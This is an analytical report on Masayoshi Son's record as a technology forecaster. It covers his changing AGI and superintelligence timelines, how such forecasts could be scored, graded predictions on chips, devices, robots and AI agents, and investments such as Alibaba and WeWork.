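# Masayoshi Son's track record as a forecaster of technology

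## Son's superintelligence forecast and how to score a forecaster

Masayoshi Son is a Japanese businessman who founded SoftBank and is its chairman and chief executive. SoftBank first distributed personal computer software and later sold broadband and mobile phone service in Japan. Its parent company, SoftBank Group, is now mainly an investor. It controls the British chip designer Arm and the telephone company SoftBank Corp., owns shares in OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), and runs the Vision Fund, a series of technology funds, the first of which opened in 2017 with about $100 billion. In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) valued these holdings, net of debt, at ¥74 trillion on June 23, 2026. His early investment in the Chinese retailer Alibaba established his reputation as an investor, and his investment in the office-rental company WeWork damaged it.

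Son also makes predictions about technology, often with dates. The boldest concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. In June 2024 he said ASI would arrive within ten years, and in June 2026 he said it would arrive within two. His earlier predictions offer some evidence about how far to trust this one, but his forecast has changed several times, so the first step is to establish what he predicted.

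### The forecast since 2023

Son gave the first version in October 2023 at SoftBank World, the group's yearly conference for business customers. Reuters reported that he expected AGI within ten years and ASI in twenty, which implies 2033 and 2043. Reuters described this as his first timeline for AGI, though in 2017 he had already predicted the "singularity" for 2047, using the word to mean the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reported that in the same 2023 speech Son predicted AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030.

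Eight months later, at the shareholders' meeting of June 21, 2024, Son brought both dates forward. Newsio's *SoftBank CEO says AI that is 10,000 times smarter than humans* (2024), a reprint of a CNBC report that relied on live translation from Japanese, reports that he predicted AGI in three to five years and ASI in ten. In February 2025, he said AGI would come much sooner than two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025). In early June 2026, he told CNBC that ASI was coming "in the next two years", according to Quartz's summary of the interview.

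| When Son spoke | AGI | ASI | How he described the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | by 2033 | by 2043 | AGI: 10 times the sum of human intelligence. ASI: 10,000 times human intelligence |
| June 2024 | 2027 to 2029 | by 2034 | AGI: 1 to 10 times smarter than humans. ASI: 10,000 times any human genius |
| February 2025 | before February 2027 | no date | no figure reported |
| June 2026 | no date | by mid-2028 | smarter than humans in 70–80% of subjects, perhaps 10 times smarter than average people in those |

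None of these deadlines has passed as of December 2026, so every row is open.

The last column matters as much as the dates. If intelligence could be added up person by person, ten times the sum of eight billion people would equal eighty billion people. The AGI of October 2023 would then exceed the ASI of June 2024 by a factor in the millions, depending on how many ordinary people equal one genius. Son presumably did not mean this, but the AGI date came closer partly because he lowered the threshold for AGI.

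Son's description of ASI changed in a similar way. The description in the table's last row comes from *AI is designing OpenAI's next AI model and shows Superintelligence is near* (Griffin, 2026), which retells the CNBC interview and is a weaker source than the others. If it is accurate, Son expects something over the next couple of years that is close to what he called AGI in 2024. Whether he is right about 2028 could depend entirely on which description he is held to. The lower bar is plausible, but by his own numbers the other is a thousand times higher.

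In his signed message to investors of June 24, 2026, about three weeks after the interview, Son gave no date for ASI. He wrote that he could work for another 10 or 15 years and wanted to bring ASI to life in his seventies. He will be 70 in mid-2028, so this is consistent with ASI arriving in either two years or ten. He also added the condition that ASI must be "guided by wisdom", which is harder to test than cleverness.

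### The private estimate of four years

Son told CNBC that his real estimate in 2024 was four years, although he had announced ten. Griffin quotes him as saying he had been "trying to be conservative because people get shocked".

Four years from 2024 and two years from 2026 are both 2028, so by his own account Son's belief did not change between the two statements, even though his public date moved by six years.

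This removes one reason for taking the new forecast seriously, which was that Son seemed to have cut his estimate from ten years to two because he had learned something important from OpenAI's leadership. He said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its engineers had told him that an AI model was designing a future model. But if he already expected 2028 two years earlier, this news did not produce the date and at most made him more confident in it.

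The remark also makes it unclear whether Son believed his 2023 forecast that ASI was twenty years off. He has explained only the 2024 figure. Either he privately shortened his estimate by about fifteen years in eight months, or in 2023 he was already giving a more conservative number than he believed.

Scoring has to use Son's public statements, because they are the only ones on record before the outcome. Anyone can claim two years later to have privately held a better view. But a score for his public dates then measures what he chose to tell an audience, which he admits was not what he thought. A listener in 2026 cannot know whether "two years" is his belief or another figure picked for effect, or in which direction he might have adjusted it.

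"Within ten years" is a deadline, so if ASI arrives in 2028, the 2024 statement comes true along with the 2026 one and the ASI half of the 2023 one. Counting these as three successes would be a mistake because they all forecast the same event. If mid-2028 passes without ASI, the 2026 statement fails, but the 2024 statement stays open until 2034 and the ASI half of the 2023 one until 2043.

### Why nobody can measure "10,000 times smarter"

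Son bases the figure on a comparison with goldfish. Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）*, a Japanese school newsletter, quotes at length from his October 2023 speech, in which he said that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person, so the gap between people and AI in twenty years will resemble the gap between goldfish and people today. AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) reports that he repeated the comparison when speaking to South Korea's president in December 2025.

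That is a ratio of neuron counts. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but nobody concludes that they are three times smarter. The goldfish comparison illustrates well enough how large a gap in understanding could be, but it doesn't provide a unit for measuring intelligence.

Saying that one thing is 10,000 times another requires a scale with a true zero and equal steps, like length or weight, and intelligence tests do not have one. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, with the average set at 100, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not 40% smarter than average and an IQ of one million means nothing. Exams have a maximum score, so on an exam where people score 50%, no machine can do more than twice as well, and Son's threshold can never be reached. Speed does allow ratios, but calculators passed the threshold decades ago by multiplying more than 10,000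 times faster than a person.

Junichi Miyakawa, the head of SoftBank Corp., repeated Son's 10,000 figure in an October 2024 speech. According to SoftBank (2024), he added that if AI kept up its pace, people would no longer be able to measure intelligence with known methods. If he is right, no one could check Son's forecast.

AI companies are also looking for a way to measure how intelligent AI is. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, replied in December 2026 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

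A definition without a multiplier would be more useful. SoftBank's *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023) defines ASI as AI that surpasses human intelligence "for every task and problem". Under that definition, a claim that ASI had arrived would be false if people still did better at even one task. This test is much broader than one covering 70–80% of subjects.

### Other people's dates, and AI in December 2026

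In October 2023 Son said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade, but he was not. Elon Musk had warned that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025, Taylor noted at the time, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that developers were "very close" to machines more intelligent than people. AI researchers as a group were much more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran that same month. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and 50% by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task. That standard is less demanding than Son's superintelligence, which would be 10,000 times smarter than any genius.

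The survey is three years old, and a lot has happened since. In December 2025 AFP wrote that scientists still considered ASI a long way off but thought AGI could arrive within a decade. That one-line news summary gives no names or numbers, so it is weak evidence. Still, Son's date of 2028 is clearly at the early end of the forecasts.

By December 2026, AI agents often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the summer of 2026 and found a statistical tie. These results make Son's low bar look reachable by 2028, but his high bar is still undefined.

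Son expects to get from one to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which each model designs a smarter successor until human engineers can no longer follow. There is evidence for the early stages. Quartz cites OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". It also cites Anthropic's figure that by May its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, though this might come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. For Son's date to hold, AI would have to reach that point and then improve quickly, all within about eighteen months from December 2026.

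### The money behind the forecast

Son has a financial interest in his forecast. According to *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (Constantin, 2026), SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for roughly 13% of the company, and raised the last $10 billion of it through the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record. High-yield bonds pay more interest because lenders see more risk of default. A $40 billion bridge loan, short-term borrowing that SoftBank must later replace, paid for another part. In November 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) reported that SoftBank lost ¥1.1 trillion ($7 billion) in the three months through September, compared with a profit of ¥2.5 trillion a year earlier. SoftBank's shares had lost about a third of their value over the year.

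Son's stake in AI seems to bias his forecast. He needs lenders and shareholders to stay patient, so he has good reason to say that the payoff is two years away and to dismiss doubts. In July 2026, he called the question of whether AI is a bubble "absurd".

The other reading is that the stake shows he means it. "I am going all in", he told shareholders in SoftBank Group (2025), and the borrowing bears him out. Chronology helps him a little too. He gave his first dates for AGI and ASI in October 2023, before SoftBank's first money went into OpenAI in 2024, so the OpenAI stake cannot explain where the idea came from. (He did already own most of Arm, which had listed on the stock market only weeks before, and he told the same audience that Arm was core to the AI revolution.)

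Both readings can be true, since people tend to believe what they have paid for. But SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is strong evidence only that Son expects AI to be very valuable, and weak evidence for any particular ASI date. Every investment implies a prediction about what must happen for it to make money. If $64.6 billion bought 13%, SoftBank breaks even, before interest, when OpenAI is worth about $500 billion. A profitable software company could be worth that without being anywhere near superintelligence. And if ASI arrived in 2028 but a competitor built it, the investment might do badly.

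### Scoring predictions

A prediction is resolvable if it has a date and a measure, so that people who disagree about it beforehand can agree afterwards on whether it came true. Son's ASI forecast has a date but no usable measure. He does make resolvable predictions, such as his July 2026 claim that building AI would cost $5 trillion a year by 2040. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* pointed out that he showed no working for this figure. It may well be wrong, but people can check it in 2040.

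Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often he is right. If a calibrated forecaster makes a hundred predictions at 80% confidence, about eighty come true. You cannot judge calibration from one prediction, and hardly from five, because someone guessing coin tosses will get four in a row right one time in sixteen.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines confidence and outcome in a single number. The score for one prediction is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all predictions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A claim made with 99% confidence scores (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001 if it comes true and (0.99 − 0)² = 0.98 if it does not, so one such miss adds about as much to the total as 9,800 hits.

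The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If you believe an event has probability q but announce p, your expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time gets an average penalty of about 0.196 if he always says "99%", and 0.16 if he always says "80%". The rule discourages shading a forecast, such as announcing ten years while thinking four, but it would have worked on Son only if he had given probabilities, such as one for ASI by 2028 and another for ASI by 2034.

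Son gives no probabilities. He says that he is "super serious" or "confident", so whoever scores him has to supply the number. The choice makes little difference. Reading his certainty as 90% instead of 99% lowers the penalty for a wrong forecast from 0.98 to 0.81 and raises the penalty for a correct one by less than 0.01. Deciding which of his statements are clear enough to score matters much more.

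Son's returns can't replace a score of his forecasts, because profit depends on how much an investor wins when he is right as well as on how often he is right. Son reports that SoftBank's net asset value grew about 25-fold between 2010 and 2026, and few people with poor judgment manage that. But suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten companies, nine go to zero and the tenth returns fifty times the money. He is $40 billion richer, though nine of his ten implied predictions were false. His profit is the same however confident he was, but his Brier score is not. If he was 90% sure each would succeed, his score is 0.73, far worse than a coin-tosser's. If he gave each a 10% chance, it is 0.09, which is good.

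An investor can also be right about a technology and still lose money by paying too much for it or selling too early. SoftBank's shares fell roughly 90% after February 2000, even though the internet kept growing.

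## His technology predictions of 2010, 2017 and 2025

Son's technology predictions are easier to judge than his investments, because the price he paid doesn't affect whether a prediction was right. Most of the ones that can be checked come from a presentation to shareholders in June 2010, speeches in 2016 and 2017 around his purchase of Arm, and a speech to business customers in July 2025.

The 2010 presentation lasted two hours and had 133 slides, according to Quartz. Its published text, SoftBank Group's *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision*, covers the next 30 years and then the next 300. Part of it is a business plan for SoftBank to become one of the world's ten most valuable companies by 2040, which Son thought would require a market value of about ¥200 trillion. Son told shareholders "We are not futurists" and said that carrying out the vision mattered more than predicting accurately, but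 he gave numbers and dates that can be checked.

### Chips and brain cells

Son predicted that by 2018 a single chip would hold more than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. He based the date on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He chose 30 billion because that was his figure for the number of brain cells in the human cerebrum.

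Son was off by about a year. The largest processors of 2018 included Graphcore's Colossus, with 23.6 billion transistors, and Nvidia's Volta, with 21.1 billion. AMD's Rome processor reached 39.5 billion in 2019, using several pieces of silicon in one package, and in 2020 Nvidia fitted 54.2 billion onto a single piece. Son evidently meant processors, since the slides in SoftBank (2016) give 3 billion as the starting figure for 2010, which matches the largest processors of that year. Memory chips had passed his predicted figure much earlier, with 128 billion transistors in a stack of flash memory sold in 2007.

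Son's eight-year forecast missed by only one year, so it counts as right. It took little insight, though, because anyone who started from 3 billion in 2010 and doubled it every two years would have got to 30 billion in about 2017. Son's contribution was to trust a trend that nearly held.

Son then made a much bolder prediction, that by 2040 the number of transistors on one chip would be 100,000 times the number of brain cells, or 3 quadrillion. (The English text says "computer chips" here, but the 2016 slides show that he meant transistors.) Going from 30 billion in 2018 to 3 quadrillion in 2040 takes about 16.6 doublings, or one every 16 months.

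Chips have not kept that pace. Nvidia's Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion transistors, 16 times as many as Volta had in 2017, which is a doubling every 27 months. At that rate, the largest processors of 2040 will have about 25 trillion transistors, less than 1% of the 3 quadrillion Son predicted. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with 4 trillion, and it would take 750 of those to match his figure. Son's prediction for 2040 will almost certainly fail unless chipmakers find a very different way to build chips.

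Memory is also behind schedule. Son expected chips in 2040 to have a million times the memory of those in 2010, so that a $300 iPhone might store 30,000 years of video. The largest iPhone storage option was 32 gigabytes in 2010 and 2 terabytes in 2025, on a phone that costs about $2,000. Capacity grew 64-fold, or six doublings, in those 15 years. Reaching a million-fold increase by 2040 would take another 14 doublings.

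The transistor count matters to Son's superintelligence forecast because he treated it as a measure of intelligence. His reasoning, as Inverse explained in 2017, was that neurons and transistors both work by switching on and off, so their numbers can be compared. In 2010 he used the same argument to predict that in a hundred years people would be less than amoebas compared with a single chip. In later speeches he made a milder comparison, likening people to goldfish.

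The count of brain cells was doubtful from the start. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the part most involved in reasoning. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Chips overtook the cortical count in the mid-2010s and the whole-brain count in the early 2020s, but machine intelligence did not change notably at either point.

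A bigger problem is that a neuron does far more than a transistor. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but whether it fires depends on the timing of incoming signals and on thousands of connections, called synapses, which differ in strength and change as the brain learns. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London showed in 2021 that an artificial neural network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Running such a network takes a great many transistors.

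Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times, so no fixed number of transistors is equivalent to a neuron. The same chip can also run a spreadsheet or a language model, so its transistor count doesn't determine how intelligent the result will be. Son was right to expect that more computing power would help make AI smarter, but he had no way to calculate a date from the number of transistors.

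### Books, CDs and computers that teach themselves

In the same presentation Son said it was "almost 100% certain" that within 30 years trucks would no longer carry magazines, books or music CDs. This is the closest he came to giving a probability.

CDs are disappearing. American shipments fell from about 250 million in 2010 to about 33 million in 2024. In Japan, sales of printed magazines fell over the same period from about ¥1.05 trillion to ¥410 billion. Sales of printed books have declined much less. In Japan they fell from about ¥820 billion to ¥590 billion, and Americans bought about as many in 2024 as in 2010.

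If these declines continue at the same rates, in 2040 Americans will still buy about 3 million CDs, and Japanese readers will spend ¥140 billion on printed magazines and ¥400 billion on printed books. Son was right that sales would fall, and his forecast for CDs may be close enough. But he said that all three would disappear, and printed books probably won't. If "almost 100%" means 99%, his Brier penalty for being wrong would be 0.98, nearly the maximum. With a forecast of 70%, he would have made much the same point about digital media and risked half the penalty.

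He did better with what he called "brain computers". Conventional computers, he said, can calculate only when someone programs them, whereas a brain computer would collect knowledge and work out its own algorithms. This is a fair description of machine learning, the method behind today's AI. Researchers had worked on it for decades, but in 2010, two years before neural networks took over image recognition, few heads of telephone companies were building their plans around it. He also predicted the arguments now well under way about whether people should allow machines smarter than themselves, and whether they would lose control of them.

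The dates are odd, however. Son put brain computers in the 300-year part of the vision, predicting that people would take them for granted by 2310. He put automatic translation between languages there too, but six years later the slides in SoftBank Group (2016) listed Skype's translator as a practical use of AI. His translation prediction therefore counts as right, but he expected the technology too late, which contradicts the idea that he always expects things too soon.

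### The singularity and an IQ of 10,000

By 2017 he expected machine intelligence much sooner. In February he told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that computers would pass human intelligence within three decades, and that by then a single chip would match an IQ of 10,000. The Japan Times (2017) quoted him as adding, "I really believe this." In New York that September he said of his investments that he had "only one belief", the singularity, according to Axios. The following month he told an audience in Riyadh that there was "no more debate, no more doubt" that it would come this century. Futurism's *SoftBank CEO Promises “Super Artificial Intelligences” With IQ of 10,000* gave his date as 2047.

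The IQ figure of 10,000 is untestable because nobody could write or grade a test for it. The usual scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, of 15 points, so an IQ of 10,000 is (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660 standard deviations above average. In a population of eight billion, the highest scorer should be a little over six standard deviations above average, at an IQ of about 195.

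SoftBank's 2016 slides place an IQ of 10,000 on a bell curve marked in steps of 15 points. They also give Leonardo da Vinci an IQ of 205 and Galileo 185, though both died centuries before IQ tests existed. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported the 10,000 figure as 1,000 times the average human. IQ scores can't be meaningfully multiplied, but multiplying the average of 100 by 1,000 would give 100,000.

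Son's date of 2047 for the singularity is more useful. He used the word for the point at which machines overtake people. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularize the singularity, expected computers to match people by 2029, 18 years before Son's date. Futurism compared Son's date with Kurzweil's 2045, but that was for machine intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined, so 2029 is the fairer comparison.

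Son's 2017 forecast was earlier than that of most AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Respondents from Asia expected this in about 30 years, much like Son, while those from North America expected it in 74. In the team's 2023 survey, the 50% date moved to 2047, the year Son had named in 2017.

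Son took a position well ahead of most specialists, and they later moved toward it. This is probably the best evidence in his favor, but it doesn't make his prediction a success yet, because the specialists are also only forecasting. He also claimed certainty where the researchers gave even odds, and he could have been lucky, since his argument from transistors was a bad one. If 2047 turns out to be wrong, it now looks more likely to be too late than too early, and Son has since moved to much earlier dates.

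### A trillion devices and ten billion robots

Son justified buying Arm with a forecast about the internet of things (IoT), meaning everyday objects and machines with chips and a network connection. SoftBank's October 2016 slides projected that more than a trillion IoT devices would accumulate between 2016 and 2035. Arm adopted the idea. Sparks (2017) credited the vision to Son in *White Paper* and predicted that companies would build one trillion devices between 2017 and 2035.

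The prediction implies average shipments of about 53 billion a year for 19 years. Shipments in 2025 were about 5 billion, and an industry forecast for 2035 is 10.4 billion. Even if companies shipped 10.4 billion every year from 2017 to 2035, the total would be just under 200 billion, a fifth of the prediction. To meet the deadline, shipments would have to average roughly 100 billion a year for the nine years that remain.

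Arm clearly did not mean to include the radio tags used on clothes and parcels in its trillion devices. It expected companies to spend $750 billion on connectivity modules for the devices, or 75 cents each, whereas a radio tag costs a few cents and has no battery. Manufacturers ship tens of billions of these tags a year, so a trillion would be achievable if each tag counted as a device.

In Barcelona, Son also said that Arm, which designs chips that other companies make, would deliver about a trillion IoT chips over the next 20 years, according to a Reuters story in Fortune, *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017). The Drum's *Softbank CEO at MWC* gives a trillion as the number shipped in 2016 alone, which must be a mistake, because SoftBank's slides show a total of just over 86 billion since Arm's founding.

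Son's forecast of a trillion chips for the internet of things in 20 years requires an average of 50 billion a year. Arm's customers shipped 14.8 billion chips of all kinds in 2015 and have more recently shipped about 30 billion a year, a rate that would give 600 billion over the 20 years to 2037. That is within a factor of two of the forecast, but it includes phone and server chips, which Son was not talking about. The forecast has until 2037 to come true and will probably fall short, though by less than the device forecast.

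In Barcelona Son predicted that there would be 10 billion smart robots by 2040, and The Drum noted that he included smart cars. In New York seven months later he gave the date as 2047, by which time he said there would also be 10 billion people.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024. Households buy around 20 million robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. If the household robots last five years, roughly 100 million are in use, and Son's predicted total is about a hundred times higher. Reaching it would take growth of about 22% a year until 2047, or 33% a year until 2040. Even if the world's roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles were all counted as robots, the total would still be more than 8 billion short of his.

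Growth like that is not impossible, particularly if AI makes robots much more useful, so this prediction is more plausible than the one about a trillion devices. But Son also said the robots would be "smarter than mankind", so simple robots such as vacuum cleaners don't count towards it.

### A billion AI agents

The 2025 prediction had the shortest deadline. On July 16 Son told business customers in Tokyo that SoftBank was developing a system of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. heise online's *Softbank*, retelling an article from the trade publication Light Reading, reported that he wanted to put the first billion agents to work "this year", a reporter's paraphrase, and trillions later, with no date given. In his message in SoftBank Group (2025), the company's annual report, Son described a different and much vaguer aim for the end of 2025, which was to launch "one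 of the world's largest AI agents".

According to IEEE ComSoc's *Softbank developing autonomous AI agents* (2025), Son called reaching a billion agents "challenging" and admitted that SoftBank had not yet built the software to create and coordinate that many. He estimated that doing one person's work would take about 1,000 agents, each costing ¥40 a month.

These numbers are inconsistent. At 1,000 agents per person, a billion agents would do the work of a million people. SoftBank Corp., the telephone company, had asked each employee to make 100 agents over the summer, and SoftBank (2025) reported that they had made more than 2.5 million by the end of August. That suggests a staff of about 25,000, whose work would take 25 million agents at Son's ratio.

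Son's prediction of a billion agents, as reported, was about 400 times too high compared with the 2.5 million made. Coverager's *SoftBank CEO says society that coexists with AI is near* reports that Junichi Miyakawa, the head of SoftBank Corp., was still citing "more than 2.5 million" as he looked ahead to 2026. His figure covers only one company in the group, but for the prediction to be right, the others would have had to make nearly all of the billion. Employees also made these agents by hand as a training exercise, whereas Son had described agents that would copy and improve themselves.

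Son made a sounder prediction in the same speech when he said the era of human programmers was ending within SoftBank. He gave no date, but AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so the direction looks right. Missing his forecast of a billion agents hasn't made him more cautious. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, he predicted 100 trillion agents by 2040, which is 100,000 times the earlier figure.

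### Grades as of December 2026

Of the predictions with firm dates, only the transistor count for 2018 and the agent target for 2025 have fallen due.

| Prediction | Due | Grade | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010: 30 billion transistors on a chip | 2018 | Right, about a year late | Processors passed it in 2019 |
| 2010: 3 quadrillion transistors on a chip | 2040 | Open, very unlikely | 336 billion on Nvidia's largest in 2026 |
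| 2010: no books, magazines or CDs on trucks | 2040 | Open, unlikely | CDs nearly gone, books still selling |
| 2010: computers that teach themselves | 2310 | Right, but centuries early | Machine learning is now standard |
| 2017: singularity | 2047 | Open, plausible | Researchers' 50% date moved from 2061 to 2047 |
| 2017: chip with an IQ of 10,000 | 2047 | Untestable | No test defines such a score |
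| 2016–2017: a trillion IoT devices | 2035 | Open, almost certainly wrong | On course for under 200 billion |
| 2017: a trillion Arm IoT chips | 2037 | Open, unlikely | About 30 billion Arm chips of all kinds a year |
| 2017: 10 billion smart robots | 2040 or 2047 | Open, unlikely | Roughly 100 million, mostly household machines |
| 2025: a billion AI agents at SoftBank | End of 2025 | Wrong | 2.5 million reported |

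## WeWork, the Vision Fund and the earlier successes

Few of Son's dated predictions have reached their deadlines, but his hundreds of investments imply predictions that can also be checked. He has been right about technologies and markets more often than about companies, and his judgement of prices has been even worse.

### Yahoo, Alibaba and the iPhone

SoftBank invested $2 million in Yahoo in 1995 and more than $100 million in 1996, when Yahoo was a small company that sorted websites into a directory. Son was betting that the web would become a mass medium and that advertisers would pay to appear on the page where people started, and he was right about both. Google overtook Yahoo within a few years, and Verizon bought Yahoo's main business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion, but by then SoftBank had sold many of its shares at far higher prices. Yahoo Japan, SoftBank's joint venture with Yahoo,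 remained a leading website after the American original had declined.

In January 2000 SoftBank invested $20 million in Alibaba. About 9 million people in China were online, and Alibaba's website listed Chinese manufacturers for foreign buyers. Son has said that its founder, Jack Ma, had no business plan and no revenue, and that the look in Ma's eyes persuaded him. SoftBank invested about $60 million more in 2004. At the end of Alibaba's first day on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2014, SoftBank's stake was worth about $75 billion, hundreds of times what it had paid.

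Son was right that Chinese commerce would move online and that Ma would find a way to profit from it. But he can't have predicted the business that made most of the money, because Alibaba didn't open its consumer marketplace, Taobao, until 2003 or its payment service until 2004.

The iPhone is a better example of technological foresight. Son says he showed Steve Jobs a sketch of an iPod with a telephone in it before Apple announced any phone, and that Jobs promised him the Japanese market. Only Son has told this story in detail, but SoftBank did pay about $15 billion, mostly borrowed, for Vodafone's struggling Japanese network in 2006, and in 2008 it became the only company selling the iPhone in Japan. Japanese phones already had email, television and contactless payment, so it was not obvious that people would want Apple's. They did, and SoftBank's mobile customers grew from about 15 million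 in 2006 to nearly 29 million in 2012.

### The dot-com crash

Alibaba was one of hundreds of internet companies in which SoftBank held shares in early 2000. SoftBank's own shares kept dropping after their 90% fall, and at their 2002 low they were about 99% below their February 2000 peak. Roland Berger's *SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son* puts Son's personal loss at an estimated $70 billion, more than anyone had lost before.

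Son was right that the internet would transform business, but wrong in his implied prediction that these companies, at these prices, would make money soon enough to survive. SoftBank had backed Webvan and Kozmo, which delivered groceries and snacks to homes, and both closed in 2001. Similar services became common about fifteen years later, when most people had smartphones. An investor who shared Son's view of the internet and bought SoftBank shares at their 2000 peak had to wait until 2024 to break even.

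### What SoftBank paid for WeWork

Adam Neumann and Miguel McKelvey founded WeWork in New York in 2010. The company rented whole floors of office buildings, often for 15 years, fitted them out attractively and sublet them by the desk or room, often by the month. Neumann presented WeWork as a technology company, and Son agreed that it was one.

SoftBank and the Vision Fund invested $4.4 billion in WeWork in August 2017, at a valuation of about $20 billion, and promised roughly $4 billion more in 2018. In January 2019 SoftBank added $2 billion at a valuation of $47 billion. Son had wanted to spend $16 billion and take control, but the Vision Fund's main outside investors, the state funds of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, objected. His lieutenants also objected, but he overrode them, according to Fortune (2023).

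WeWork published its accounts in August 2019 in preparation for listing on the stock market. It had lost $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion, and it had committed to pay $47 billion in future rent. The filing also disclosed that Neumann part-owned buildings that WeWork rented. Investors balked, Neumann resigned as chief executive in late September, and WeWork withdrew the share offering six days later.

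In October 2019 SoftBank agreed to a $9.5 billion rescue of WeWork at a valuation of about $8 billion, 83% below the valuation it had accepted in January. With the rescue, SoftBank and the Vision Fund had invested or committed more than $18 billion, according to KrASIA's *SoftBank's Son defends Vision Fund at Saudi conference*. SoftBank later cut back the part of the rescue that would have bought out other shareholders.

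The pandemic then emptied WeWork's offices. The company did go public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, but it never made an annual profit. It filed for bankruptcy on November 6, 2023, with nearly $19 billion in debt (Steinberg and Pollard, *WeWork’s rapid collapse comes to a close as the once high-flying startup*, 2023). SoftBank still owned about 60% of it (Reuters, *SoftBank’s WeWork, once most valuable US startup, succumbs to bankruptcy*, 2023).

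Business Insider's *SoftBank has lost more than $14 billion by betting on WeWork* (2023) puts SoftBank's cumulative loss on WeWork at $14.4 billion. Fortune estimated a loss of $11.5 billion on the shares, with another $2.2 billion in loans still at risk.

### What Son got wrong about WeWork

Son sketched out a plan in which WeWork would be worth $10 trillion by 2028, according to Eliot Brown and Maureen Farrell's book *The Cult of We* (2021). That was about a third of the value of all listed American companies at the time. Even after the failed share offering, he showed investors a slide in November 2019 on which WeWork's profits rose year after year.

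At the same presentation he admitted that his judgement had been poor, saying he had overrated Neumann and ignored his faults, especially in how he governed the company. In April 2020 he told Forbes that SoftBank had paid too much and believed too much in Neumann. He predicted that new managers would still earn SoftBank a decent return, but they did not.

These explanations cover the founder and the price, but not the mistaken claim that office leasing could grow like software, which bears most directly on Son as a forecaster of technology. Once a software company has written a program, serving another customer costs it almost nothing, so profits can grow much faster than expenses. WeWork needed another desk for every customer. Running its buildings cost about $1.5 billion in 2018, over 80% of its revenue, and an app could do little to reduce that. Rapid growth also made WeWork more fragile,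 because its customers could leave within months while it owed rent for years.

Investors had already balked at WeWork's accounts in 2019, when offices were full. Covid was bad luck and later made the outcome much worse. The weaker claim, that companies would want flexible office space, was true. WeWork's older rival IWG, the owner of Regus, had been selling it since 1989. IWG had nearly twice WeWork's revenue in 2018 and made a profit, yet the stock market valued it at less than $5 billion in 2019. Son paid nearly ten times as much for the same percentage stake in WeWork, which was losing money.

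Son seems to have judged Neumann much as he had judged Ma, by personal impressions. He toured WeWork's headquarters for about 12 minutes before deciding to invest, and he later encouraged Neumann to be crazier. That approach had worked very well in 2000, and Son may have learned too much from that one success. Neumann himself made a lot of money. Fortune (2023) lists $578 million for shares he sold to SoftBank, a $185 million non-compete agreement and a $106 million settlement payment.

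### The Vision Funds

Son based the Vision Funds on a much broader prediction, that AI would disrupt every industry. He still held this view when he met American investors in March 2020, according to Inc42's *No More Investments In Competing Businesses*. AI may well do so, but most of the companies he invested in during the early years were not developing it. They offered services such as taxi-hailing, hotel rooms and dog walking, and used AI, if at all, to match customers with suppliers or to set prices.

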